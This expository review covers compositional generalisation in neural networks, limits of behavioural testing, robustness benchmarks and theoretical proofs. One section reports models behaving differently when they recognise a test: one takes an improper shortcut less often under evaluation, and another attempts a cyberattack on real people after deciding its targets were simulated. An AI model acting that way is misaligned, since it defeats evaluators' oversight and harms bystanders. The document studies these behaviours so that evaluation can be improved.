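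On the validation episodes, the new transformer answered 95.2 per cent of the queries correctly, but its accuracy varied widely. It exceeded 99 per cent on queries without a function word and was only 74 per cent on queries whose main function word could join two strings of any length. Easy queries make up most of the test set and most of the training data, where 69 per cent of the queries have two to four words.

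For the behavioural tests, Willkomm and colleagues generated longer queries but kept the answers to at most eight circles. Accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on two-word queries to 64.5 per cent on eight-word queries, even though the training data included queries of eight words. It was 16.3 per cent at nine words, just beyond the training range, and below 1 per cent at ten or more. The decline from three to eight words also occurred when they used the same grammars and study examples for every length, so harder grammars were not the cause.

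More evidence about a grammar did not help either. A network trained with 14 study examples answered about 90 per cent of the queries correctly when given 14, but only 2 per cent when given 40. The extra examples also made the input longer, so this result does not isolate the effect of the extra evidence. Still, anyone working out rules from examples should have found the task easier with 40 than with 14.

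Lake and Baroni had reported that their best network could infer rules absent from its training. Willkomm and colleagues confirmed this for rules that pair familiar components in a new way. The transformer scored 95 per cent on these and 96 per cent on comparable familiar rules. When they moved a function word to the front, so that "fep dax" replaced "dax fep", accuracy fell to 45 per cent. The study examples demonstrated the new word order just as often, and the network could reproduce 91 per cent of the examples that used it. The network seems to substitute new words into patterns it has practised, and to do worse when a rule fits none of those patterns.

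### Correct parts and an incorrect whole

The most striking failure involves two function words whose rules are both of a familiar kind. One, which I will call "flip", swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The other, "keep", leaves the order unchanged.

The study examples show that "keep" applies before "flip", just as multiplication comes before addition. In the table, colour names replace the invented colour words.

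| Query | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| red flip green keep blue | green blue red | 100% |
| green blue red flip yellow | yellow green blue red | 98.8% |
| red flip green keep blue flip yellow | yellow green blue red | 0% |

The first five words of the third query are the first query, and replacing them with their correct answer gives the second query. Willkomm and colleagues tested 5,000 such sets of three, and the network never answered the third query correctly. In 80.5 per cent of cases it reversed all four colours, as if "keep" were another "flip".

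This result matters more than the failures on longer inputs because it can't be attributed to length. Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that MLC does not extend to longer outputs, and a defender can treat that limit as a matter of productivity or compare it to the limits of human memory. Here, the full query has seven words and the answer four circles, both well within the training range. The network is perfectly accurate on queries of the same length with three "flips", so the number of steps is not the problem. It also reproduces every study example, and only one answer is consistent with those examples. Lake and Baroni define systematicity as the ability to produce new combinations from known components, and in this case the network demonstrably handles the components.

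The network scores above zero on some chains. It scores 2.6 per cent when "keep" comes first and last, with "flip" between them, and the examples make "flip" apply first. On other mixtures of three function words, its accuracy ranges from 26 to 99 per cent. Judging by its own answers, the network would nearly always succeed if someone split the full query and fed its answer to the first part back in as input for the second. Splitting commands helped large language models on SCAN in the same way.

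### The case for the defence

Lake and Baroni wrote that MLC works when a new episode is in distribution with respect to the training episodes, and that it does not automatically handle "unpractised forms of generalization". Repeating a circle nine times and putting a function word first are both outside that limit. These failures show how narrow the learned ability is, but they do not contradict the 2023 paper, because Lake and Baroni never claimed that MLC would succeed on every new grammar.

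Whether the limit also covers the failed chain depends on what "in distribution" means. Willkomm and colleagues count the chain as covered by training because its length and both its rules are within the training range. A defender could reply that such a query may still be rare, since 76.5 per cent of training queries apply at most one function rule. That would make the failure less surprising, but the defender would also be conceding that the network needs practice with particular combinations, which a systematic learner is not supposed to need.

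A better defence is that Lake and Baroni claimed only that their network was as systematic as people, who got about a fifth of the original queries wrong. Nobody has yet given people the 25 queries that the network always got wrong, or the chains of "flip" and "keep", so Willkomm and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the comparison. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and think that the defenders of MLC should find out. It is hard to imagine a person who can learn to repeat a circle three or five times but not four. How people would do on the chains is harder to guess, because they might also lose track of the order in which to apply the rules.

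Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, also want researchers to judge networks and people by the same empirical standards, using "species-fair" tasks that put both on a relatively even footing. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* adds another result that supports the defence. After meta-learning on many tasks, a network did well on combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it also learned better when similar trials came in blocks than when they were mixed.

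Irie and Lake (2024) generalise this approach in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that ordinary training neither rewards a network for combining familiar parts in new ways nor gives it enough practice at doing so, which makes networks look less capable than they are. Large language models may get some of this practice from ordinary text, for example when an article introduces a new term and then uses it in several phrases. Irie and Lake acknowledge that practice with one kind of problem will probably not carry over to very different ones, and suggest that larger models and more varied problems may be necessary.

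Doubling the width of Willkomm and colleagues' transformer raised its validation accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. More varied training is more promising than greater size, and puzzles with visual grids provide some evidence for this. Willkomm and colleagues report that Philipp Mondorf and co-workers trained a network with examples of two-step transformations, and that it then solved 87 per cent of three-step problems, even though it had not trained on any problems that long. Without the two-step examples, it solved 21 per cent.

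Willkomm and colleagues expect wider training to extend the range of queries that a network can handle, but not to guarantee success outside that range. If training included the failed chain, success on it would show only that the network had learned one more pattern. They propose training on a wider range of grammars and then testing the network on chains that are still missing from the training data. Practice has produced the general ability that Lake and Baroni sought if the network can answer those chains whenever it can answer their parts, but not if the failures have only moved to other chains.

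## What test results can and cannot show about reliability

Most people who rely on an AI system have to judge it by its test results, because they did not train it and cannot examine how it works. Their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. The model passed these tests.
2. The tests represent the inputs it will receive in use.
3. The model treats like inputs alike.
4. So the model will be reliable in use.

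The third premise is the assumption of systematicity, but the other two also need checking.

### What counts as passing

Even the record of whether an agent passed a test can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks such as handling refunds and bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. With the faulty tasks included, agents looked more overconfident than they were, because some had confidently solved a task but were marked as failing it.

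An agent may also complete a task once and fail it the next time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Average scores were low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

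An evaluator who runs each task once cannot see how much an agent's results vary between runs. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing a task on each run, and the runs are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of completing the task five times in a row. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that rankings of agents, and decisions about whether to deploy them, also vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge that grades the results.

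### Two lookup tables

In the Stanford lecture on the limits of behavioural testing, Potts imagines a model that decides whether a number written in words is even or odd. It is right about "four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three". But the model only has a list of these five numbers with their answers, and it answers "odd" to everything else, so it gets "twenty two" wrong.

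A second model correctly classifies "twenty two", "five", "eighty nine" and "fifty six" as odd or even. It looks up only the last word, so it calls "twenty two" even because "two" is even. It answers "odd" when the last word is missing from its table, as "sixteen" is, so it gets "sixteen" wrong. With each model, the tester learned which input to try by looking inside it, and no earlier test had hinted at the fault. A third model gets "sixteen" right, but a tester who has seen the first two has little reason to trust it.

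The example depends on how the tester chose the numbers. The first model is wrong about 46 of the 49 even numbers from 1 to 99, so it has only about a 4 per cent chance of classifying five random numbers from that range correctly. The second model's faults are harder to find. If its table contains the words "one" to "nine", it is wrong about 13 numbers in the range: ten, twelve, fourteen, sixteen, eighteen, and the multiples of ten from twenty to ninety. A random sample of twenty numbers would include none of these about 6 per cent of the time. If somebody adds the missing words to the table, no sample from 1 to 99 can reveal a fault, but the model will still call "two hundred" odd.

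### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and a tester draws n of them independently at random. The probability that the tester sees no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs or more, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests is at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. Passing all 3,000 therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. For any large number of tests n, the bound after no failures is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

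The calculation holds even for a lookup table, but a failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000, and an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the industrial standard would take about 300,000 random tests with no failures, and the aviation target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

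The bound is also much weaker for any small subset of the inputs. If 1 per cent of users write in a certain dialect, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of their messages. If all 30 pass, the failure rate for those users could still be nearly 10 per cent.

Like any test score, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

A learning problem is underspecified when several solutions fit the data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen demonstrated this by training 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy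 ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". It was not possible to tell from the ordinary test scores which copies would do better on these pairs.

In a more recent study, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, both by itself and inside harnesses. A harness is a program that stores long texts outside the model and lets it work on one piece at a time. The model by itself often scored higher on the short training tasks, but on tasks 2 to 64 times as long it did worse than the best harness, whose scores stayed close to its training scores. Someone who compared only the training scores would often have picked the wrong system for long documents.

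The result shows that a system that scores higher on one set of tasks can behave worse on another. It is not evidence about chance differences between training runs, because these systems, unlike the copies of BERT, differ in design. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in training that whatever works best on the training tasks will also work nearly best on the evaluation tasks.

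### Changes in wording

If a model treats like inputs alike, a typing error or an extra space should not change its answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brittlebench* on eight widely used benchmarks. They introduced typing errors and spacing changes, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added material such as emotional phrases, and had the language model GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. In 99.8 per cent of the cases they checked, the altered question still contained all the crucial information.

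The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Padding around the prompt | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
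| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Typing errors and spacing changes reduced every model's accuracy, while paraphrases made little difference to most. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may be easier than the original because it standardises the wording. Rabanser and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, but many of the agents they tested were sensitive to them. Agents take many steps to complete a task, so a small difference at the start may be more likely to change the result.

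These effects are large enough to influence a buyer's choice. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in 63 per cent of cases.

Because gains and losses can cancel out in an average, Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then

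Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

Suppose a test has two questions, each in four versions. Model A gets every version of one question right and every version of the other wrong. Model B gets two versions of each question right. Both models score 50 per cent with a total variance of 0.25, but all of A's variance is between the questions, while all of B's is between versions of the same question. A's user can learn which question to avoid, but B's user cannot tell from the question whether the answer will be right.

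For most of the open-weight models, about half the variance was between versions of the same question. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the share was lower but still above a quarter. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the experimenters ran each version only once and could not separate that effect from random variation between runs.

Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing only slightly reduced its drop in accuracy on the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The newest models in the main comparison date from 2025, so the exact figures probably don't describe the best current systems.

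### Correct definitions and incorrect use

Exams can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. A model that answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere has what the paper calls potemkin understanding.

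"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. They also failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example or to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not.

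In a separate test, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified what they had written. The two answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for o3-mini.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. They support this with examples but do not report giving people the same tasks. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would write a bad one, so the failures to produce examples are less convincing than the failures to classify them. Lengthening the test to require several correct classifications as well as a correct definition made success on further examples only modestly more likely.

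### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use because it recognises that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release check in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, whether it was being evaluated. This does not mean that the model concluded it was being evaluated or behaved differently as a result.

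There is some evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that offered an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison covers only one artificial environment. If the effect is general, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will underestimate how often it takes shortcuts in real use.

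Anthropic has looked for the same problem in the internal states of its models, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent of those for Claude Opus 5.5, a judge found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the test results for this change.

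A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could still be perfectly systematic, because it would treat all tests one way and all real tasks another. The evaluator would see only the tests, so a larger sample would not help unless the model also could not tell test inputs from real ones.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During an evaluation by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour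 as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour therefore loses more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does.

### Failures that the data explain

Failed tests can be misread too. In the Stanford lecture, Potts points out that researchers have an incentive to blame the model, because a proof that transformers cannot learn a basic feature of language would be a major result, while a gap in the training data would not. He gives the example of the sequence 3, 5, 7, which continues with 9 if the rule is odd numbers and 11 if it is primes. It would be unfair to fault someone for answering 9 when you were thinking of primes.

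The same thing can happen in logic. Suppose the training data show that a compound statement is true when p and q are both true, and also when p is false and q is true. "p or q" fits these data, but so do "if p then q", q by itself, and a statement that is always true. When p is true and q is false, "p or q" is true but "if p then q" is false. A network that learns "if" when the tester meant "or" can therefore still fit all its training data.

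Potts calls a test fair if the model has seen enough data to support the generalisation that the test requires. Without certainty about this, the tester cannot tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the data. Liu and colleagues proposed a way to find out in 2019, called inoculation by fine-tuning. The tester takes a model that does well on its original test and badly on a new challenge set, trains it further on a small number of challenge examples, and then repeats both tests. There are three possible results:

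| Original test | Challenge test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still good | Much better | The training data had a gap |
| Still good | Still bad | The model has a weakness |
| Worse | May improve | The challenge examples are unusual or faulty |

Potts and his group applied this to negation. Pizza is food, so "pizza was served" implies "food was served", but not the other way round. Negation reverses the implication, so "the children are not holding plants" implies "the children are not holding flowers". Many papers had reported that the best models for judging such implications could not handle this reversal, but negation was also rare in the benchmarks they had been trained on.

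The group built a dataset called MoNLI to separate the two explanations. They took sentences from SNLI, a standard benchmark for the task, and used a dictionary-like database to replace a word with a more specific one, such as "food" with "pizza". Each pair of sentences gave two examples, one in each direction. The positive part of MoNLI has about 1,500 examples without negation, and the negative part has a similar number with negation. To make the task hard, the group included some words only in the test data.

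A version of BERT trained on SNLI did very well on SNLI and on the positive part of MoNLI, but its accuracy on the negative part was almost zero. Each example has two possible labels, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. A score near zero means that the model was following a rule, probably one that ignored the word "not". After a little fine-tuning on negative examples, its accuracy on them was excellent, and it did as well on SNLI as before. The training data therefore caused the original failure. BERT could learn the pattern and apply it to words missing from the fine-tuning examples.

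This finding shows that BERT's design didn't cause the failure, but the classifier would still have given its users wrong answers on these sentences until somebody fine-tuned it. The success after fine-tuning is also limited to sentences of the kind in MoNLI, and doesn't show that BERT would handle "nobody", "hardly" or two negations in one sentence.

### Wording a claim that the evidence supports

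"The classifier is reliable on restaurant reviews" goes beyond anything that a test on a sample can establish. A developer could instead write:

> Version 2 of the classifier agreed with human readers on all 3,000 reviews in a random sample of this site's English-language reviews from October 2026. At 95 per cent confidence, its error rate on reviews drawn in the same way is below about 0.1 per cent. Only about 30 of the reviews were in dialect, so at the same confidence we can say only that its error rate on dialect reviews is below about 10 per cent. We have not tested the effect of typing errors.

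This claim specifies the version, the source of the inputs, the sampling method and the standard of correctness, so a reader can judge whether it applies to another site or year. It also identifies a group for which there is little evidence. If the developer had tested typing errors, the claim should have given the accuracy with and without them, since an average over both would hide the difference.

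Claims about abilities need the same care. "BERT understands negation" should be narrowed to what was tested: after fine-tuning, BERT correctly judged implications between sentences with "not" that differed in one noun, including nouns absent from the fine-tuning data. Similarly, a model that defines a concept correctly has shown only that it can define it, so the developer has to test separately whether it can use the concept.

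For an agent, the claim should also include how many times the testers ran each task and the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. The intended use matters as well. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. If the agent may have recognised the tests, the developer should say so and report any attempt to measure the effect.

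None of these claims is a guarantee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

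## What a proof of compositional generalisation requires

Training data alone can never guarantee how a network will treat new combinations. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. It uses XOR, an operation that takes two binary digits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has to learn

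y = (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃

from six of the eight possible inputs:

| x₁x₂ | y when x₃ = 1 | y when x₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | not in training (correct answer 1) |
| 11 | 1 | not in training (correct answer 0) |

Each of the two missing answers could be 0 or 1, so four functions fit the training data perfectly. One of them ignores x₁ whenever x₃ is 0. It fits because x₁ is 0 in both training cases where x₃ is 0, but it gets both missing cases wrong. More copies of the same six training cases would not rule it out. A proof that the network will give the right answers therefore needs further assumptions about the task, the data and the learner.

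### Two hidden values or four

Li gives the network the same structure as the formula. One component computes a hidden value h from x₁ and x₂, and another computes the answer from h and x₃. The training data do not show what h should be.

Suppose that h has one value for both 01 and 10, and another for both 00 and 11. When the network receives 100, its second component gets the hidden value for 10 together with x₃ = 0. It got this same input in the training case 010 and learned to answer 1, so it answers 1 again. In the same way, 110 gives the second component the same input as 000, so it answers 0. Both answers are correct, and neither component has to do anything new.

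If h instead has four different values, the network can still get every training case right. But its second component has never received h's value for 10 or 11 together with x₃ = 0, so training doesn't determine its answers in those two cases.

The data also exclude any other way of sorting the four pairs into two groups. When x₃ is 1, the pairs 00 and 11 require the answer 1, while 01 and 10 require 0. A network that gave 00 and 10 the same hidden value would get one of them wrong. This argument depends on the training cases 001 and 011, because without them h could copy x₂, which fits the other four cases but gives the wrong answer to both unseen inputs.

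### The theorem

Li generalises the example to any task that one can break down into components. The theorem requires a breakdown that gives the correct answers and in which every input that a component receives in testing also occurs somewhere in training. A network that gets all the training cases right will then get all the test cases right if it meets three conditions:

- Structural alignment: the network's components correspond one to one to those of the task, and take their inputs from the corresponding places.
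- Unambiguous representation: on the training data, no hidden value stands for two different intermediate results.
- Minimised representation: on the training data, no intermediate result has more than one hidden value.

The proof works upwards from the inputs. At each step, a component receives something it received in training, so it produces the same output. The last component therefore repeats an answer that was correct in training. Li checked the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

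To get a minimised representation in the XOR network, Li added random noise to the hidden values during training and penalised large ones, which discourages distinctions that the task does not need. The network answered both unseen inputs correctly in all 25 runs. An ordinary network without the two-part structure got both wrong every time. The structured network also got both wrong every time when it trained without the noise and the penalty, or without 001 and 011, so the right structure was not enough by itself.

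Noise may help a network find structure as well as compress what it stores. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that noise which grows with a unit's activity leads networks to modular solutions that are otherwise exponentially rare.

### How much the converse assumes

The theorem also states the converse, that a network that provably generalises must meet the three conditions. This half is weaker than it sounds. Li assumes that if a network provably generalises, its components received in training every input they receive in testing, "or an equivalent condition holds". Given this assumption, a network that answers everything correctly is itself a valid breakdown of the task. The proof then compares the network with itself, so the conditions hold automatically because each component corresponds to itself and each hidden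 value stands for itself.

The converse therefore allows a network to follow any structure that produces the right answers from familiar component inputs, even if a linguist or a programmer would assign the task a different one. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are reasonable.

A designer could guarantee correct behaviour without familiar inputs, for example by building the network from two fixed XOR circuits, which would be right about all eight inputs without any training. Li could count the circuits' design as an "equivalent condition", but then the assumption would exclude very little. Li also offers a second version of the theorem, which makes familiar component inputs part of the definition of compositional generalisation. That version is clearer because it openly restricts the claim to one kind of generalisation. The half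 of the theorem that would support a guarantee doesn't depend on the assumption.

Li also uses the theorem to explain why a network from 2019 passes SCAN's "jump" test. The network gives each word two vectors, one for its role in the sentence and one for its meaning. Li proves that if training compresses these vectors as far as the data allow, and if the network attends to a single word for each action, "jump" and "run" must have the same role vector, so the network treats "jump twice" like "run twice". One grouping used in the proof puts the verb "jump" in the same class as "left" and "around", which are not verbs, but it still distinguishes every sentence pattern in SCAN.

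### How far substitution can reach

The argument about 100 depended on replacing one part of an input, 01, with another, 10, that behaves the same way. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses such replacements to define pattern matching. Two fragments are functionally equivalent if swapping them never changes the output in the contexts where the training data contain both. The learner needs k of these shared contexts before it treats the fragments as equivalent. The k-coverage of a training set is its own inputs plus every input the learner can reach from them by swapping equivalent fragments.

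In the XOR task, 01 and 10 share only one context in the training data, x₃ = 1, where the answer is 0 for both. If k is 1, that is enough to reach 100 from 010. Likewise, 00 and 11 share one context, so the learner can reach 110 from 000. Both unseen inputs are therefore in the 1-coverage of the training set, but neither is in its 2-coverage.

Li's unstructured network had this evidence and still got both inputs wrong. Coverage limits what substitution can achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will achieve it. Because coverage is a property of the data, one can calculate it before training. Unlike the module coverage that Pruthi and colleagues measured, it identifies the particular inputs that substitution cannot reach.

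Chang and colleagues tested the account on a task that leaves a network no other way to generalise. One random table maps each pair (x₁, x₂) to an intermediate token, and a second maps that token and x₃ to an output. Because the tables are random, the only regularity is that some pairs lead to the same intermediate token. Using 50 possible tokens, the researchers trained transformers with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on examples that used 70 per cent of the entries in each table, then tested them on new combinations of those entries.

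With 5,000 training examples, every such combination was in the 1-coverage, but in practice a single shared context was too little evidence. Even with 10,000 examples, accuracy was much higher on inputs whose substitutions were supported by many shared contexts, and accuracy on the others improved slowly or late. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2 per cent however long training lasted.

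Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner of this kind needs. If there are n possible tokens, the number of examples required to handle every new combination of familiar entries grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 when k is 1 and approaches 2.5 as k increases. In the experiments it was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the data required by almost five. The exponent stayed about the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger networks did not make up for missing evidence.

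Substitution fails almost completely on some tasks. In one version, x₂ affects the output both through the intermediate token and directly, so two pairs with the same intermediate token are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. The transformer failed to master this task within the usual training time, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations in its training data. After far longer training it reached 96 per cent, but its internal states still represented the intermediate token separately for each value of x₂.

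These limits apply only to learners that rely on substitution. Chang and colleagues describe two other ways to generalise. A learner may discover a general property of an operation, such as that the order of its inputs makes no difference, or it may reuse one operation in several places. Real languages have many such regularities, which the random tables deliberately removed. A language model may therefore be right about inputs outside its training data's coverage, but a proof would have to show that it has learned the regularity and not just some instances of it.

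### Other conditions that are sufficient

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, require knowledge of how the parts combine instead of requiring familiar component inputs. In their example, a network has to draw an image of two small shapes from a description of each one's properties, such as position, size and colour. At least one of the shapes is always in a fixed base configuration during training, but both can vary during testing.

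If the image were simply the sum of the two shapes' images, one could calculate every new combination from training images. Let a and b describe the two shapes and a₀ and b₀ their base configurations. Then

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀)

When one shape can hide part of the other, the training images must also show every pixel of the hidden shape at least once. If the shapes are always in nearly the same place, some pixels never appear and the network cannot learn them. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a network that fits the training data perfectly will give the correct output for every combination, provided that the data meet conditions of this kind and the network has the correct rule for combining the parts.

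R² measures how well a network's predictions fit the images. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average image. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on combinations like those in training but −0.50 over all combinations. A network that drew each shape separately and then applied the known rule for how one shape covers another scored 0.96 and 0.95, respectively. The method works because people know that rule. To apply it to language, they would have to know in advance how the meaning of "small" combines with the meaning of "elephant".

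In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) study data produced by a network that combines hidden modules. They prove that a learner with the same kind of modular design can recover the modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing exponentially many combinations.

One condition is that the training data must connect the modules. Suppose module A occurs only with B, and C only with D. Two different tasks could then produce identical training data but require different outputs when A is combined with C. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) shows that this problem affects every kind of learner on such tasks, because no learner can distinguish two tasks that produce the same data.

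*On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) proves similar results for several sequence-processing architectures, including transformers. According to Li's summary, the proofs assume, among other things, that the architecture can express the true function and that the training sequences contain sufficiently diverse tokens. All these results restrict the functions the network can learn enough that the training data determine a single answer for each new combination.

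### More data and larger networks

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks, if large enough, could do without special designs. They trained plain feedforward networks, which have no built-in modules, on tasks that each combined a few modules from a larger set. Performance on new combinations improved with more training tasks and more neurons, and the number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. This is a success for scale, because larger networks could have used their extra capacity to memorise the training tasks instead of generalising.

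A possible explanation is that memorising every task takes exponentially more capacity as tasks combine more modules. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the tasks in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof shows only that this solution exists, and whether training is guaranteed to find it is still open.

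The benefit of scale also depended on the choice of training tasks. Performance fell when some modules were missing from the training data or when groups of modules never occurred with the rest. It also fell noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, distinguish the effect of more training data from the effect of more diverse data. They trained networks to recognise two attributes of an image, such as colour and shape. When each attribute had three values and the training images showed only three of the nine combinations, quadrupling the number of images made little difference. Accuracy on the six unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower than on the three seen in training. When training included more than three quarters of the combinations,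 accuracy on the rest exceeded 90 per cent on most datasets. These results favour the networks, because the experimenters used the test images to choose the best version of each network.

Networks that had seen diverse combinations tended to represent an image as a sum of one vector for each attribute. This makes new combinations predictable:

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network's vectors add up exactly like this, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to identify both attributes in all the others. The seen combinations must also link the new pair of values in a chain, as they do here for red and circle. Large pretrained image models only partly had this structure. With two combinations per value, the best model identified some attributes with over 90 per cent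 accuracy but did much worse on others.

### What one transformer layer cannot compose

Diverse data cannot help a network that cannot represent the solution. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied questions such as "what is the profession of John's mother?", where the prompt lists each person's mother and profession. Answering requires composing two functions, one that finds John's mother and one that looks up her profession.

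In a single attention layer, every sentence in the prompt contributes to the answer at the same time. The list of professions has to make its contribution before the layer has worked out who the mother is, so that contribution must contain the whole list. A list of professions for n people, with n possible professions, takes n log₂ n bits. A layer with H attention heads, each producing d numbers of p bits, can pass on at most H(d + 1)p bits from the list. If this is less than n log₂ n by an amount R, the layer answers incorrectly with a probability of at least

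R / (3n log₂ n)

when the lists are random. For example, a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A list for 2,000 people takes about 21,930 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 14 per cent of the time, however much it has trained.

The theorem covers only transformers with one layer. With two layers, the first could find the mother and the second her profession. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper transformers have the same weakness, but they do not prove it. They do show that transformers with any fixed number of layers cannot carry out certain long chains of operations on large enough inputs, if a widely believed conjecture about computer memory is true. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the one-layer result to state-space models, an alternative to transformers.
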